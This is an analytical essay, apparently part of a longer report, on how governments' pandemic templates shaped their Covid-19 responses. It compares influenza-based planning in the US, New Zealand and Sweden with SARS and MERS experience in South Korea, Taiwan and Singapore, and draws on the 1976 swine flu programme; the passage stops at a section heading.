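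The participants joined the scenario 47 days after the first American case, after WHO had declared a pandemic. Britain's Exercise Cygnus also started in the seventh week. In the real pandemic, the 47th day after the first confirmed American case fell around 8 March 2020. The participants therefore practised for a period that began after most chances to contain the virus had passed.

The parts of the response they did practise went badly. HHS was supposed to lead but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. The main disaster-relief law did not explicitly cover an influenza pandemic, so the fund that pays for hurricane and flood relief was probably unavailable. HHS estimated that it would need more than $10 billion immediately. The country could not make enough masks, needles, drugs or vaccines, and imports would run short because other countries would be buying them too. State officials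 did not know how to request supplies, and schools closed at different times, which caused confusion.

### Which American failures came from the template

The template failed most clearly on medicines. The imaginary H7N9 virus was susceptible to the main class of influenza drugs, and the stockpiled vaccine, although it did not match the virus, could serve as a first dose. Neither the drugs nor the vaccine was any use against a coronavirus. This gap was partly unavoidable, because no government could have stockpiled a drug for a virus nobody had seen. But planners who expected to have drugs had less reason to prepare for months without them.

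Surveillance is harder to classify. In the first weeks, the CDC mostly limited testing to people who had symptoms and a link to China or to a known patient. Its staff also screened about 766,000 arriving travellers for symptoms between January and September 2020, and found nine infections. Looking for visibly sick travellers suits SARS better than influenza, and HHS had assumed in its influenza plan that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. Influenza planning probably did its damage by making missed cases seem tolerable. Officials can judge how severe an influenza season is by testing a sample of patients, but to stop an outbreak they have to find nearly every chain of infection.

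The faulty coronavirus test kits were an accident that could have happened with any new virus, but the same accident would have done less harm with influenza. The CDC sent its first kits to public health laboratories in early February 2020, and many gave positive signals for samples that contained no virus. CDC scientists later found contamination in one component and a design flaw in another. Federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until 29 February, so testing depended on one new test from one agency. For influenza, HHS already supplied test materials to every qualified state and local laboratory, and had supported a test that could identify the subtype in 20 minutes.

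HHS had found the problems with money, authority and supplies in an influenza exercise, so they would have hurt the country in an influenza pandemic as well. Its final report on the exercise is dated January 2020, the month of the first American case of COVID-19, so there was no time to correct them.

The Cato Institute disputes that planning mattered much, arguing that the United States had too many plans from too many agencies and that officials barely consulted any of them. The White House also had a playbook for high-consequence infectious diseases in general, which reporters accused the Trump administration of ignoring. If officials barely consulted the plans, the assumptions in them are unlikely to have misled anyone.

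But a template can influence people who have never read the plan. The CDC's first advice on masks in 2020 matched its advice for influenza and did not change until April. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the Food and Drug Administration, thinks the government's influenza plans led to a false reliance on measures such as handwashing. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme of 2020, was improvised, and the Cato Institute also cites it as a success that did not depend on earlier planning. But much of the programme's money went through an agency that Congress had created in the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006, one of the laws the institute blames for the excess of plans.

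### New Zealand changes its strategy

New Zealand's 2017 plan was also for influenza, but it gave officials more options than the British strategy did. Its phases included "keep it out" and "stamp it out" as well as "manage it". By the end of January 2020 the Ministry of Health had followed the plan by setting up a public health response at the border and telling local health units to start planning for contact tracing. On 3 February the government restricted entry for travellers from China.

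New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General later reviewed how the government had organised its response and reported officials' views of the plan. Early public health advice called it a "sound framework" that would need adapting for a coronavirus. Many people who had to use the plan found it outdated and hard to put into practice, and many public servants had no training in it. The official who chaired the main crisis committee soon concluded that it would not suit Covid-19.

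Politicians took longer to reach that view. On 11 March the prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, told parliament that the plan was "designed for exactly these situations". Two weeks later the country was in one of the strictest lockdowns in the world. *The Covid-19 Pandemic* (Skegg, 2021) describes how this happened. David Skegg is an epidemiologist who advised a parliamentary committee on the epidemic in 2020.

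Under an influenza plan, health workers stop tracing contacts once the virus is spreading in the community. Philip Hill and James Ussher of the University of Otago were among those who pointed out that people with the new coronavirus take longer to become infectious than people with influenza. Tracers therefore had a chance to reach contacts before those contacts infected anyone else. Their Otago colleagues Michael Baker and Nick Wilson became strong advocates of *elimination*, which means reducing transmission within a country to zero or to a very low level set in advance.

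Their other evidence came from China, where a WHO mission spent nine days from 16 February and reported on how the country had contained the outbreak. Baker and Amanda Kvalsvig write in *How Aotearoa New Zealand rapidly revised its Covid-19 response strategy* (2021) that it took time to realise that Covid-19 was so different from influenza that it needed a completely new strategy, and that early evidence from China on transmission led New Zealand to change its approach. The Chinese example was probably more persuasive than any estimate of the virus's properties, because China had just done what influenza planners thought impossible.

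The coronavirus also had a higher reproduction number than influenza, 2.4 against 1.5 according to *The End of the Elimination Strategy*. This made it harder to eliminate, but it made mitigation more dangerous too, because more people would fall ill at once. This was a serious concern for New Zealand, which had 3.6 intensive-care beds per 100,000 people, compared with an average of 12 in 22 wealthy countries.

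New Zealand's ministers feared for the hospitals before they decided to eliminate the virus. Ardern announced the lockdown when the country had 102 cases and no deaths, according to *Non-pharmaceutical strategies win coronavirus disease 2019 battle in New Zealand*, and it began on 25 March. Chris Hipkins, a senior minister, later said that the cabinet had still expected coronavirus patients to overrun the hospitals. In the following week the health minister gave a parliamentary committee a long presentation on the government's strategy that did not mention elimination. He spoke of bending the curve and spreading cases over several smaller waves. The government announced the goal of elimination the next day. On Skegg's evidence, the ministers acted first to protect hospitals and then saw that they could aim for elimination, although some later accounts present the lockdown as the first step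 of an elimination strategy.

New Zealand lost far fewer people than Scotland, which has about the same population and had lost more than 4,500 people by 11 November 2020. Skegg credits the lockdown and early border restrictions, but also geography, public support and some luck. He also thinks that being badly prepared helped, because it frightened the government into acting early. There were delays in testing, trouble expanding contact tracing and repeated failures at the border. French, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Preparing for the next pandemic*, also praise the rapid change of strategy but find that gaps in preparedness made it harder for the government to carry out.

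Influenza planners had not recommended lockdowns or border closures. When New Zealand used both against the coronavirus, influenza and other respiratory infections fell to an unprecedented degree. *Impact of the COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions on influenza* concludes that this finding supports using such measures in an influenza pandemic. It is not proof that they would work, because many people have some immunity to seasonal influenza, which makes it easier to stop than a pandemic strain. But it suggests that the old plans may have been too pessimistic even about influenza, the disease they were written for.

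### When elimination stopped fitting

A royal commission examined New Zealand's response in two phases, the first of which ended with the report *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, 2024). According to The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, the commissioners found that the influenza plan had been useful in the "keep it out" and "stamp it out" phases but had not been designed to adapt as the response changed. The public broadcaster RNZ (2024) reports that they judged the lockdowns of 2020 and early 2021 effective, but thought that stronger public health services could have made some of them unnecessary. One of their lessons is to build up these services so that decision-makers have more options in the next pandemic.

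The inquiry's second phase covered February 2021 to October 2022 and ended with NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned's *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026). The commissioners again found that the early elimination strategy had saved many lives. But they criticised the government for not adapting early enough to later variants, which spread far more easily. By then people were also tired of restrictions. The government switched to suppression in late 2021, during the Delta wave.

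New Zealand's elimination strategy had replaced an unsuitable template, but in less than two years it had become unsuitable too. The Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two* lists the commission's 24 recommendations, one of which is that a government should present elimination as temporary. The delay did harm, but most people had been vaccinated by the end of the elimination period. The Public Health Communication Centre, a New Zealand public health group, points out that elimination had allowed time for this. The commission estimates that Covid-19 has caused or contributed to about 5,500 deaths in the country since 2020. That is roughly 110 per 100,000 people, about a third of the UK's rate up to June 2023.

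New Zealand has changed its plan more slowly than it changed its strategy. Kvalsvig and Baker wanted the next plan to "make as few limiting assumptions as possible", according to Research Professional News' *Paper calls for public inquiry to inform planning for future crises*. French and colleagues propose a more practical version, with a typology of possible pathogens and a set procedure for assessing new ones. In November 2024, RNZ reported that the national plan had received only a limited update and that officials had paused further changes until the commission finished its second phase.

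### Sweden keeps to advice

Sweden's starting point was ordinary for Europe. Droogers, Ciotti and colleagues (2018), in *European Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning*, reviewed the influenza plans of 28 countries, including Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland. All but one mentioned a strategy for antiviral drugs, and 16 dated from before the end of the 2009 pandemic. The Nordic countries also have similar health services and high public trust, so comparing them comes closer than most comparisons to showing what happens when some governments drop an influenza plan and one largely keeps it.

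Denmark and Norway announced lockdowns on 11 and 12 March 2020. Sweden's Public Health Agency, whose advice the government usually follows, relied mainly on recommendations. It asked people to stay at home when ill, wash their hands, keep their distance and work from home if they could, and it told those over 70 to limit their contacts. This was close to what influenza planners had long recommended. In June, Anders Tegnell, the state epidemiologist, said on Swedish radio that it was as if the world had gone mad and forgotten everything experts had discussed.

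Sweden did use some compulsion. In March the government banned public gatherings of more than 500 people and then of more than 50, and from 1 April it banned visits to care homes. Upper secondary schools and universities taught remotely, while schools for younger children stayed open. Keeping those schools open does not follow from influenza planning, in which children are usually the main spreaders and schools are among the first places to close. The agency based the decision partly on early evidence that children played a smaller role in spreading the coronavirus.

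The Swedish government appointed a Corona Commission under Mats Melin, a former senior judge, which published its final report in February 2022. It judged the reliance on voluntary measures "fundamentally correct", and was not convinced that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns are necessary in a new epidemic. But it concluded that Sweden had done too little, too late. It said the authorities should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, including temporary closures of some indoor venues and home quarantine for people returning from ski holidays in the Alps. It also criticised the government for leaving too much of the leadership to the Public Health Agency.

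Both sides of the argument about lockdowns quote this report, and both can do so fairly, because the commission approved of Sweden's choice of measures but not of their timing or strength. In an earlier report, from December 2020, it attributed the deaths in care homes, which were among the worst losses, to the spread of the virus in society and to long-known weaknesses in elderly care that a severe influenza would also have exposed.

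### Counting Sweden's deaths

Countries count Covid-19 deaths differently, so researchers often compare *excess mortality*, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected without the pandemic. The result depends heavily on how they estimate the expected number. The simplest estimate is an average of earlier years. The table uses annual totals published by the three national statistics offices, with the average for 2017 to 2019 as the expected number.

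| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +7.9% | +1.1% | +4.1% | +4.4% |
| Denmark | +0.9% | +5.5% | +9.8% | +5.4% |
| Norway | −0.4% | +3.0% | +12.3% | +5.0% |

Sweden did much worse than its neighbours in 2020 and slightly better over the three years. Even the figure for 2020 depends on the baseline. Deaths in 2020 were 10.5% higher than in 2019, when unusually few Swedes died. Using an average of past years as the baseline ignores population growth and ageing, which raise the number of expected deaths.

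Statistical models are designed to allow for such trends, but their estimates differ too. For 2020 and 2021, WHO first estimated 56 excess deaths a year per 100,000 Swedes, then raised the figure by about a fifth after finding an error in its method. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle, estimated 91. It put Denmark even higher, at 94, a figure that Kasper Kepp and colleagues rejected as implausible in a 2022 comparison of the Nordic countries. WHO's figure for the UK was 109. Both organisations put Norway far below Sweden.

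Those who think Sweden was right to keep its plan point to its excess deaths over three years, which were no higher than its neighbours', even though it kept younger pupils in class. They argue that experts had calmly weighed the costs of closing a society before the crisis and had decided against it for good reasons. Governments that discarded this work in a few days in March harmed schoolchildren and businesses and, on this view, mostly postponed deaths.

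The counterargument is that postponing deaths was worth a great deal. About 7,000 more Swedes died in 2020 than in an average year, before they could have been vaccinated, while Norway had no excess deaths. A three-year total does not show the two extra years of life gained by a Norwegian who died in 2022 instead of 2020. Norway and Denmark also began to reopen schools in April 2020, so acting early did not commit them to long closures. Sweden's advantage over the UK is weak evidence about lockdowns in general, because the UK imposed its first one late.

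The reply is more convincing for 2020, but the plan's defenders have a better case for the period afterwards, since Sweden avoided much of the disruption to schools without a worse overall death toll. Neither side can establish how much of the difference came from the influenza template. Sweden also had a tradition of independent agencies and limited legal powers to close businesses, so it might have preferred advice to orders even with a coronavirus plan.

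### Did preparedness scores predict deaths?

In October 2019, a few months before the pandemic, researchers published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States ranked first, the UK second, the Netherlands third, Sweden seventh and New Zealand 35th. An early study by Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the index did not predict how well wealthy countries had responded. The Cato Institute takes this as a sign that extensive planning did little good and may have done harm.

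That conclusion rested on weak data. Countries with good laboratories and death records score well on the index, but they also detect a larger share of their Covid-19 deaths. They tend to be rich and to have many old people, who were far more likely to die if infected. Both effects can make well-prepared countries look worse than they were.

In 2023 Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for both in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of excess deaths instead of reported Covid-19 deaths. They calculated how many deaths each country would have had if people of each age had died at the same rate as in a reference country, and divided the estimated excess by that number. Suppose two countries of equal size each have 1,000 excess deaths, but the expected number is 2,000 in the older country and 500 in the younger one. Their ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the older country did four times better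 on this measure.

This correction reversed the result, and countries with higher scores had lower ratios, even after allowing for income. But the finding held only with the excess-death estimates of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and disappeared with those of WHO or *The Economist*. An analysis of 177 countries by Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet*, had also adjusted for age and other factors and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with low infection rates. The corrected data therefore undermine the claim that preparation made things worse, but give only uncertain support to the claim that it helped.

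Such scores would be a poor test of the influenza template in any case, because countries at the top and in the middle of the ranking had all planned for influenza. The scores mostly measure what a country has, such as laboratories, trained staff and written plans. Droogers and colleagues warned before the pandemic that reviewing written plans does not show how prepared a country is. The United States had the highest score, but its health department had just learned from its own exercise that it could not direct the rest of the government.

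## Coronavirus experience in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

Officials in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore used earlier coronavirus outbreaks as their template for Covid-19. SARS had reached Taiwan and Singapore in 2003, and MERS had reached South Korea in 2015. From these outbreaks, the three governments had learned to invest in testing, tracing and quarantine, measures that influenza planners elsewhere had expected to be of little use. In 2020, Covid-19 killed seven people in Taiwan, 29 in Singapore and about 900 in South Korea, a country of 52 million. But the same experience led officials in Singapore to watch for people with fevers, and they missed an epidemic among workers, most of whom had no fever.

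### What South Korea changed after MERS

A businessman flew home to South Korea from Bahrain on 4 May 2015 and fell ill with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) a week later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *The first case of the 2015 Korean Middle East Respiratory Syndrome outbreak*, found that he visited four medical facilities and came into contact with 742 people before he entered the National Medical Center on 20 May. The outbreak grew to 186 cases and 38 deaths, making it the largest outside the Middle East. According to *The Spatial Allocation of Hospitals With Negative Pressure Isolation Rooms in Korea*, the authorities isolated more than 12,000 people, and nearly all infections were linked to hospitals. About 44% of those infected were hospital patients, 38% were relatives or visitors, and 17% were medical staff. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*,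 attributes 153 of the cases to five patients, one of whom infected 85 people.

South Korea had too few laboratories to find such patients quickly. The national disease agency ran every test until 30 May, when 17 regional government laboratories joined. Five commercial laboratories followed on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, by which time the outbreak was close to its peak. No company had an approved MERS test, so hospitals had to use kits sold for research, and officials first had to work out which ones were reliable. In *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*, Park, Kim and Lee (2025), who all work for the agency, conclude that demand for tests can grow faster than anyone expects and that a government has to bring in private laboratories early.

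In 2016 the government introduced *emergency use authorisation* for tests, which lets laboratories use a new kit before the regulator fully licenses it. The government also gave the agency more authority, full-time epidemiologists and a 24-hour operations centre, and the agency formed a standing group with private experts. Parliament changed the infectious disease law so that officials would publish information about patients' movements in an emergency and could obtain phone location data and card records to trace contacts. Hospitals added *negative-pressure rooms*, in which fans keep contaminated air from escaping. But according to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, nobody had built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases by 2020.

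### Ten days to a national testing network

The agency first used the new approval system in the 2016 Zika epidemic, when it took about 60 days to approve tests and prepare private laboratories, compared with ten days in 2020. South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January. After only four cases, the agency decided to bring in private laboratories, and on 28 January it invited manufacturers to apply for emergency approval. It published its own test method the next day for them to use as a reference. The regulator approved the first kit on 4 February. On 7 February, 47 medical institutions began testing, after their staff completed training and passed a proficiency test. National capacity rose from 2,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

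Eleven days later the agency reported the 31st case, which was linked to the Shincheonji Church in Daegu, and on 20 February it began testing about 9,000 of the church's members there. *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction* reports that by 28 March the country had tested 369,530 people and found 9,645 cases, or one for every 38 people.

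The United States had the same legal tool and also approved its first kit on 4 February. By 25 February it had tested 425 people, against more than 35,000 in South Korea. Kim traces the difference to the emergencies that prompted each law. Congress created the American procedure after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to distribute drugs and vaccines quickly, while the Korean rules cover only medical devices such as test kits. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the faulty American kits would have caused delays under any law. But Kim's explanation also fits the vaccine rollouts, which began in December 2020 in the United States and in late February 2021 in South Korea, although South Korea had also been slow to buy doses.

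Some of the speed was luck. The Covid-19 test worked on the same principle as the one for Zika, so the agency could reuse its procedures, and Korean companies could make the kits. Park and colleagues expect that a completely new kind of pathogen would take longer. Even so, South Korea's most useful lessons from MERS were about its own institutions, such as how soon its laboratories ran out of capacity, and these still applied to a virus that spread quite differently.

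### Too few beds in Daegu

MERS was rare enough for hospitals to isolate every patient. South Korea began 2020 with a policy of admitting everyone with confirmed Covid-19. *Lessons from a COVID-19 hospital, Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 21 February hospitals in Daegu had been able to take only 15 of the city's 59 patients because they lacked negative-pressure rooms. Soon more than 2,000 people were waiting at home for a bed, and several died there or on the way to hospital (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Community Treatment Centers for Isolation of Asymptomatic and Mildly Symptomatic Patients*). Admitting every patient is workable only when cases are few, but neither study traces the policy to MERS, so the connection is an inference.

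The government changed course within two weeks. On 2 March it opened its first treatment centre for people with mild or no symptoms, and by 19 March it had 16 centres with 3,818 beds, in converted dormitories and state-run institutions. Choi and colleagues followed 568 patients in three centres. Three quarters had no symptoms during their stay, and only 12 had to move to a hospital.

Hospital staff in Daegu remembered that one patient in a crowded emergency room had caused much of the 2015 MERS outbreak, and they repeatedly closed their emergency rooms after unrecognised Covid-19 patients came in. *How to keep patients and staff safe from accidental SARS-CoV-2 exposure* reports that six of the main emergency rooms closed 27 times between 18 February and 26 March 2020, for 769 hours in total. The closures left other emergency patients with fewer places to go, but experience with MERS also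 protected staff. Doctors with that experience helped convert a general hospital for Covid-19 patients in a single day, and only one of the 906 health workers who served there by late June caught the disease.

### Quarantine in Taiwan

Taiwan had 764 negative-pressure rooms when SARS arrived in 2003, but the disease still spread through its hospitals. In 2004 the government set up a national command centre to coordinate health, border and transport officials in an epidemic. On 31 December 2019, inspectors began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever and signs of pneumonia. In late January the government linked health insurance records to immigration records so doctors could see where patients had travelled. From 19 March it barred most foreign visitors and required everyone who arrived to quarantine for 14 days, which officials monitored through mobile phones.

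The inspections had the same weakness as the SARS template, because they missed passengers who were infected but not yet ill. Quarantine corrected this, since a traveller who stays at home for 14 days will usually fall ill or recover there, and officials do not need to know who is infected. The system kept deaths extremely low for more than a year. In May 2021, when few people had been vaccinated, the virus got past it and caused an outbreak that killed more than 800 people.

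### Fevers and masks in Singapore

SARS infected 238 people in Singapore and killed 33. Chan Yeng Kit, the health ministry's most senior official, recalls in *Behind the Mask*, a book about the country's health services, that officials based many assumptions about Covid-19 on SARS, including "symptoms, temperature taking, incubation period". They screened travellers from Wuhan for fever, isolated patients and traced their contacts.

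Researchers at Harvard University called Singapore's detection of cases a "gold standard", but its contact tracers could need up to four days to find and quarantine all of a patient's close contacts, according to the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023). That had been fast enough for SARS but was too slow for the new virus. Even with the three-day delay that Ferretti and colleagues assumed, R would have stayed above 1. Singapore later cut the time to less than a day and a half with a phone app, a wearable token and digital check-ins, but people were slow to adopt them.

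Singapore's government at first advised people to wear masks only if they felt unwell. This would have been reasonable for SARS, because people without symptoms rarely spread it. In mid-April 2020 the government made masks compulsory in public, and the reversal damaged public trust. The Singapore Prime Minister's Office also attributes the early advice to WHO's guidance and a shortage of masks. The national stockpile was large enough for hospitals and for emergencies such as smoke haze, but not for daily use by everyone, and other countries had banned exports.

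SARS was probably not the main cause of the original advice, since the American CDC gave the same advice about masks using influenza as its template. The timing of the change suggests that beliefs about transmission mattered too. Singapore reversed its policy about two months before WHO changed its guidance, after Singapore's own investigators found that people without symptoms were infecting others. The Prime Minister's Office now thinks that the government should have been less definite from the start and encouraged people to make their own masks.

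### The outbreak in the dormitories

About 300,000 migrant workers, mostly young men from South Asia and China, lived in dormitories in Singapore. As many as 20 shared a room, and the largest compound had space for 25,000, according to *Heterogenous COVID-19 transmission dynamics within Singapore*. After SARS and the 2009 influenza pandemic, the government had required dormitories to have sick bays, isolation wards and quarantine plans, all of which relied on someone noticing that a worker was ill.

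Doctors in Singapore found the first dormitory case on 8 February 2020, and officials followed the procedures they had written after SARS. They thought these would be enough because the prevailing view was that people without symptoms could not spread the virus. At the end of March they discovered several clusters within a week. On 5 April they locked down two dormitories, but over the next three days the virus spread to at least nine more. On 7 April the government closed most of the country's workplaces, partly to keep the outbreak from overwhelming the hospitals.

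The Singapore Ministry of Health's *Measures to Contain the COVID-19 Outbreak in Migrant Worker Dormitories* (2020) records that by December, 54,505 of the 58,320 people in Singapore who had tested positive in a standard laboratory test were dormitory residents. Antibody tests, which detect past infections, showed that nearly half of all dormitory residents, about 150,000 people, had caught the virus. Only two of these workers died. Officials had missed roughly two in three infections among the residents while they were happening.

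Poor housing is the main rival explanation. *Differential impacts of health systems and sociocultural environment on vulnerable populations* points out that workers in such housing could not keep their distance from one another. Crowding and silent spread also made each other worse. If each infected worker would otherwise infect six others (an illustrative figure), and officials isolated everyone perfectly at the first symptom, R would be 0.6 for a disease with the 10% silent transmission of SARS, and the outbreak would end. With the 56% that Ferretti and colleagues estimated for the new virus, R would be 3.4. Perfect isolation could therefore have overcome the crowding if the new virus had spread silently as little as SARS did.

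Officials also lacked information unrelated to SARS. They did not know which block a worker lived in, and no one had a complete record of workers who had seen a doctor for a cough or fever, because some had gone to charities. Tests were scarce and took at least 12 hours in the laboratory. The Prime Minister's Office concludes that the government should have tested a sample of workers early on, whether or not they felt ill. A few dozen tests a week might have shown that the assumption about symptoms was false.

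### Were both templates equally wrong?

Singapore's health minister argues in *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health* (2024) that East Asian governments planned from SARS and Western ones from influenza, and that both approaches proved unworkable because they were "fundamentally responses to the last war". The SARS template did fail on several points. SARS had been short, regional and mostly confined to hospitals, so Singapore, according to its Prime Minister's Office, had stockpiled important medical equipment mainly for hospitals and was not prepared for an epidemic that lasted years.

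But the two errors had different consequences. A government that tries to contain a virus and fails has usually slowed it down, and it has tracers, laboratories and quarantine rules that it can expand. A government that planned to let the virus spread has to create these during the epidemic, as the UK did. Acting on the SARS template was therefore the safer mistake for a severe disease, but it could be the worse one for a mild disease, because the government would close borders and quarantine thousands of people to prevent little harm.

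### Other reasons for the low death counts

Geography probably helped. Taiwan is an island, Singapore has only two road links to Malaysia, and almost nobody crosses South Korea's land border. But the UK is also mostly an island, and Singapore received 19 million visitors in 2019. South Korea never fully closed its border to travellers from China, although some experts wanted it to. Border controls explain little of South Korea's result, though they may explain much of Taiwan's.

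Age matters most for Singapore. *Lessons from abroad* (Hong, 2020) reports that about 10% of its population was over 65, compared with 22% in Italy. Because so many cases were among young workers, the low death rate is weak evidence about the quality of the response. The total number of deaths is a better measure. *Speech by Mr Ong Ye Kung, Minister for Health* (Ong, 2023) puts it at more than 3,700 by the end of 2022, including about 2,000 that doctors had not recorded as Covid-19. That is about 65 per 100,000 people, roughly a fifth of the UK's rate up to June 2023, though the two countries counted deaths differently.

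All three governments were also rich and well organised. Singapore spent 72 billion Singapore dollars on its response over two years, about half of it from savings. South Korea had its own manufacturers of test kits and more hospital beds per person than almost any other wealthy country. These strengths would have helped whichever template the governments had used.

Privacy law is also often cited as an explanation, because Korean officials could use phone and card data that many European governments could not. The law probably made tracing faster, but South Korea had passed it in response to MERS, so it is partly an effect of the template rather than a separate cause. Singapore launched its tracing app in March 2020, but the app had little effect for several months, so it does not explain the low number of deaths that spring. Trust in the app also suffered when the government disclosed that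 the police could use the data, after promising that only contact tracers would.

Public acceptance is just as hard to separate from experience of earlier epidemics. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* cites a poll in which Koreans followed health advice more closely in 2020 than they had during MERS. Mask sales in South Korea grew from 0.67 trillion won in 2015 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in 2020. People who remember an epidemic may protect themselves regardless of their government's plan.

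### What so few countries can show

ten Have (2021), in *COVID-19 Policy Response in Europe and Asia*, a master's thesis, compared Vietnam, South Korea and Singapore with Belgium, the UK and Germany in the first wave. Written pandemic plans predicted results only to a limited extent. Experience of SARS went with better results, but exceptions in both groups showed that it was not enough to predict them. The grouping is also loose, since South Korea had only a handful of SARS cases in 2003 and learned mainly from MERS.

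Toronto had one of the largest SARS outbreaks outside Asia, yet Covid-19 killed about 15,000 Canadians in 2020. New Zealand had almost no experience of SARS but very few deaths. Experience with a coronavirus was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a low death count. These few examples cannot show how many deaths such experience prevents on average. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore differed from Europe in too many other ways to isolate the effect of experience, and they copied one another, so they are not three independent trials.

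The record of what officials did is better evidence of a template's effect than the death counts, because nobody can say how many deaths the template prevented or caused. South Korea brought in private laboratories early, under rules it had written because of MERS. Officials in Singapore applied SARS procedures in the dormitories and have said which assumption misled them.

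## How officials pick a precedent, in the 1976 swine flu programme and in experiments

South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore took their templates from epidemics their own officials had recently managed. In 1976, American health officials used a much older template, the 1918 influenza pandemic, after soldiers at a training camp caught a related virus. Within six weeks President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people before it stopped the programme, and the pandemic never came. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed these decisions for the next health secretary from official files and interviews with the participants.

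### Thirteen sick soldiers

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the influenza cases were the then common Victoria strain, but on 12 February the CDC's laboratory identified swine influenza in four soldiers, including the dead man. Investigators eventually found 13 cases, and blood samples suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. By March they had found no other outbreak among people anywhere in the world.

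Viruses of this type had last circulated among people in the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 had antibodies. The virus's surface proteins also differed from those of the strains then circulating, a change experts call an *antigenic shift*. Most experts believed that a pandemic always followed such a shift. Worst of all, they blamed a similar virus for the 1918 pandemic, which had killed about 20 million people, 500,000 of them in the United States.

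The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Manufacturers had just finished making the next winter's vaccine and needed to order new eggs soon to grow another. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but did not discuss these figures. Reuel Stallones, an epidemiologist, summed up the mood by saying that those who believed in preventive medicine had no choice. The committee agreed that companies should produce the vaccine and that officials should plan how to give it to people. It did not decide whether to vaccinate people if no further cases appeared.

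Officials described the danger in stronger terms as the news moved up through the government. Three days later David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote in a memorandum that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza, and listed the American deaths of 1918 among the facts. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget director that the 1918 virus would return and that projections showed it would kill a million Americans that year. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some committee members may have had separate doubts about whether the virus would spread and whether it would be severe. If each had a 2% chance, the chance of both was 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500. If the chance of spread was 20% and the chance of severity was still 2%, the chance of both was only 1 in 250.

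On 24 March Ford asked a room full of scientists whether anyone objected to vaccinating the country. Nobody spoke, and that afternoon he announced the programme and asked Congress for $135 million.

Insurers then refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits. In August, after a deadly lung disease among war veterans in Pennsylvania had briefly looked like swine influenza, Congress made the government liable for claims. Vaccination began on 1 October. On 11 October three elderly people in Pittsburgh died soon after receiving injections at the same clinic, and nine states suspended their programmes, although investigators found no link to the vaccine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported a vaccinated patient with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, and more cases followed.

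The government halted the programme on 16 December. By January, researchers estimated that vaccination made the syndrome eleven times more likely, with a risk of about 1 in 105,000 of developing it and 1 in 2 million of dying from it. Among 40 million people, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths. In a severe pandemic, this harm would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefit, but there was no swine influenza for the vaccine to prevent.

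### The questions nobody pursued

Few of the officials could remember 1918, but many had grown up with stories about it. When Mathews's staff heard about Fort Dix in a meeting, they began telling their families' stories of the pandemic. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, had heard from his father, a doctor, how troops had to bury the dead in a Pennsylvania town. Mathews gave Ford a new history of the epidemic.

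Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine committee, asked what evidence about the disease should make officials stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had already rejected stockpiling in discussions with his staff, because a vaccine takes two weeks to protect people and air travellers could spread the virus faster than that. His concern was reasonable, since even sceptical state officials later said that they would have needed two months to plan and vaccinate after a second outbreak. But the committee never compared the consequences of that delay with those of injecting millions of people unnecessarily.

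Nobody had answered Alexander's question, so the plan did not change when the disease failed to appear. In July Ford asked Cooper whether anything had changed since March. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were falling every week, but nobody had given Ford a number in March that could now be lowered.

Officials also gave little thought to the most likely outcome, a vaccination campaign without a pandemic, in which the public would notice every death that happened to follow an injection. After the Pittsburgh deaths, the CDC explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day. If a million people in that age group were vaccinated, 100 to 120 would die within a day even if the vaccine were perfectly safe. Officials could have published this figure before the campaign began, but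 they feared that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

Besides 1918, officials had in mind the pandemics of 1957 and 1968, when vaccines had come too late, and they were anxious not to lose time again. They modelled their response on the polio vaccination campaign. Cooper consulted Albert Sabin, whose polio vaccine had reached 100 million Americans in two seasons. Neustadt and Fineberg consider polio a poor guide, because its vaccine gave lasting protection against a stable and well-understood virus. Influenza vaccine protects for about a year, and many illnesses that people call flu have other causes.

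The 1918 precedent only partly explains why some questions went unasked. Stallones wanted to raise the standing of epidemiology, Cooper wanted to promote preventive medicine, and Sencer did not want to encourage the sceptics on 10 March. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the programme to "seven or eight personal agendas" that converged in light of memories of 1918.

### The case for the decision

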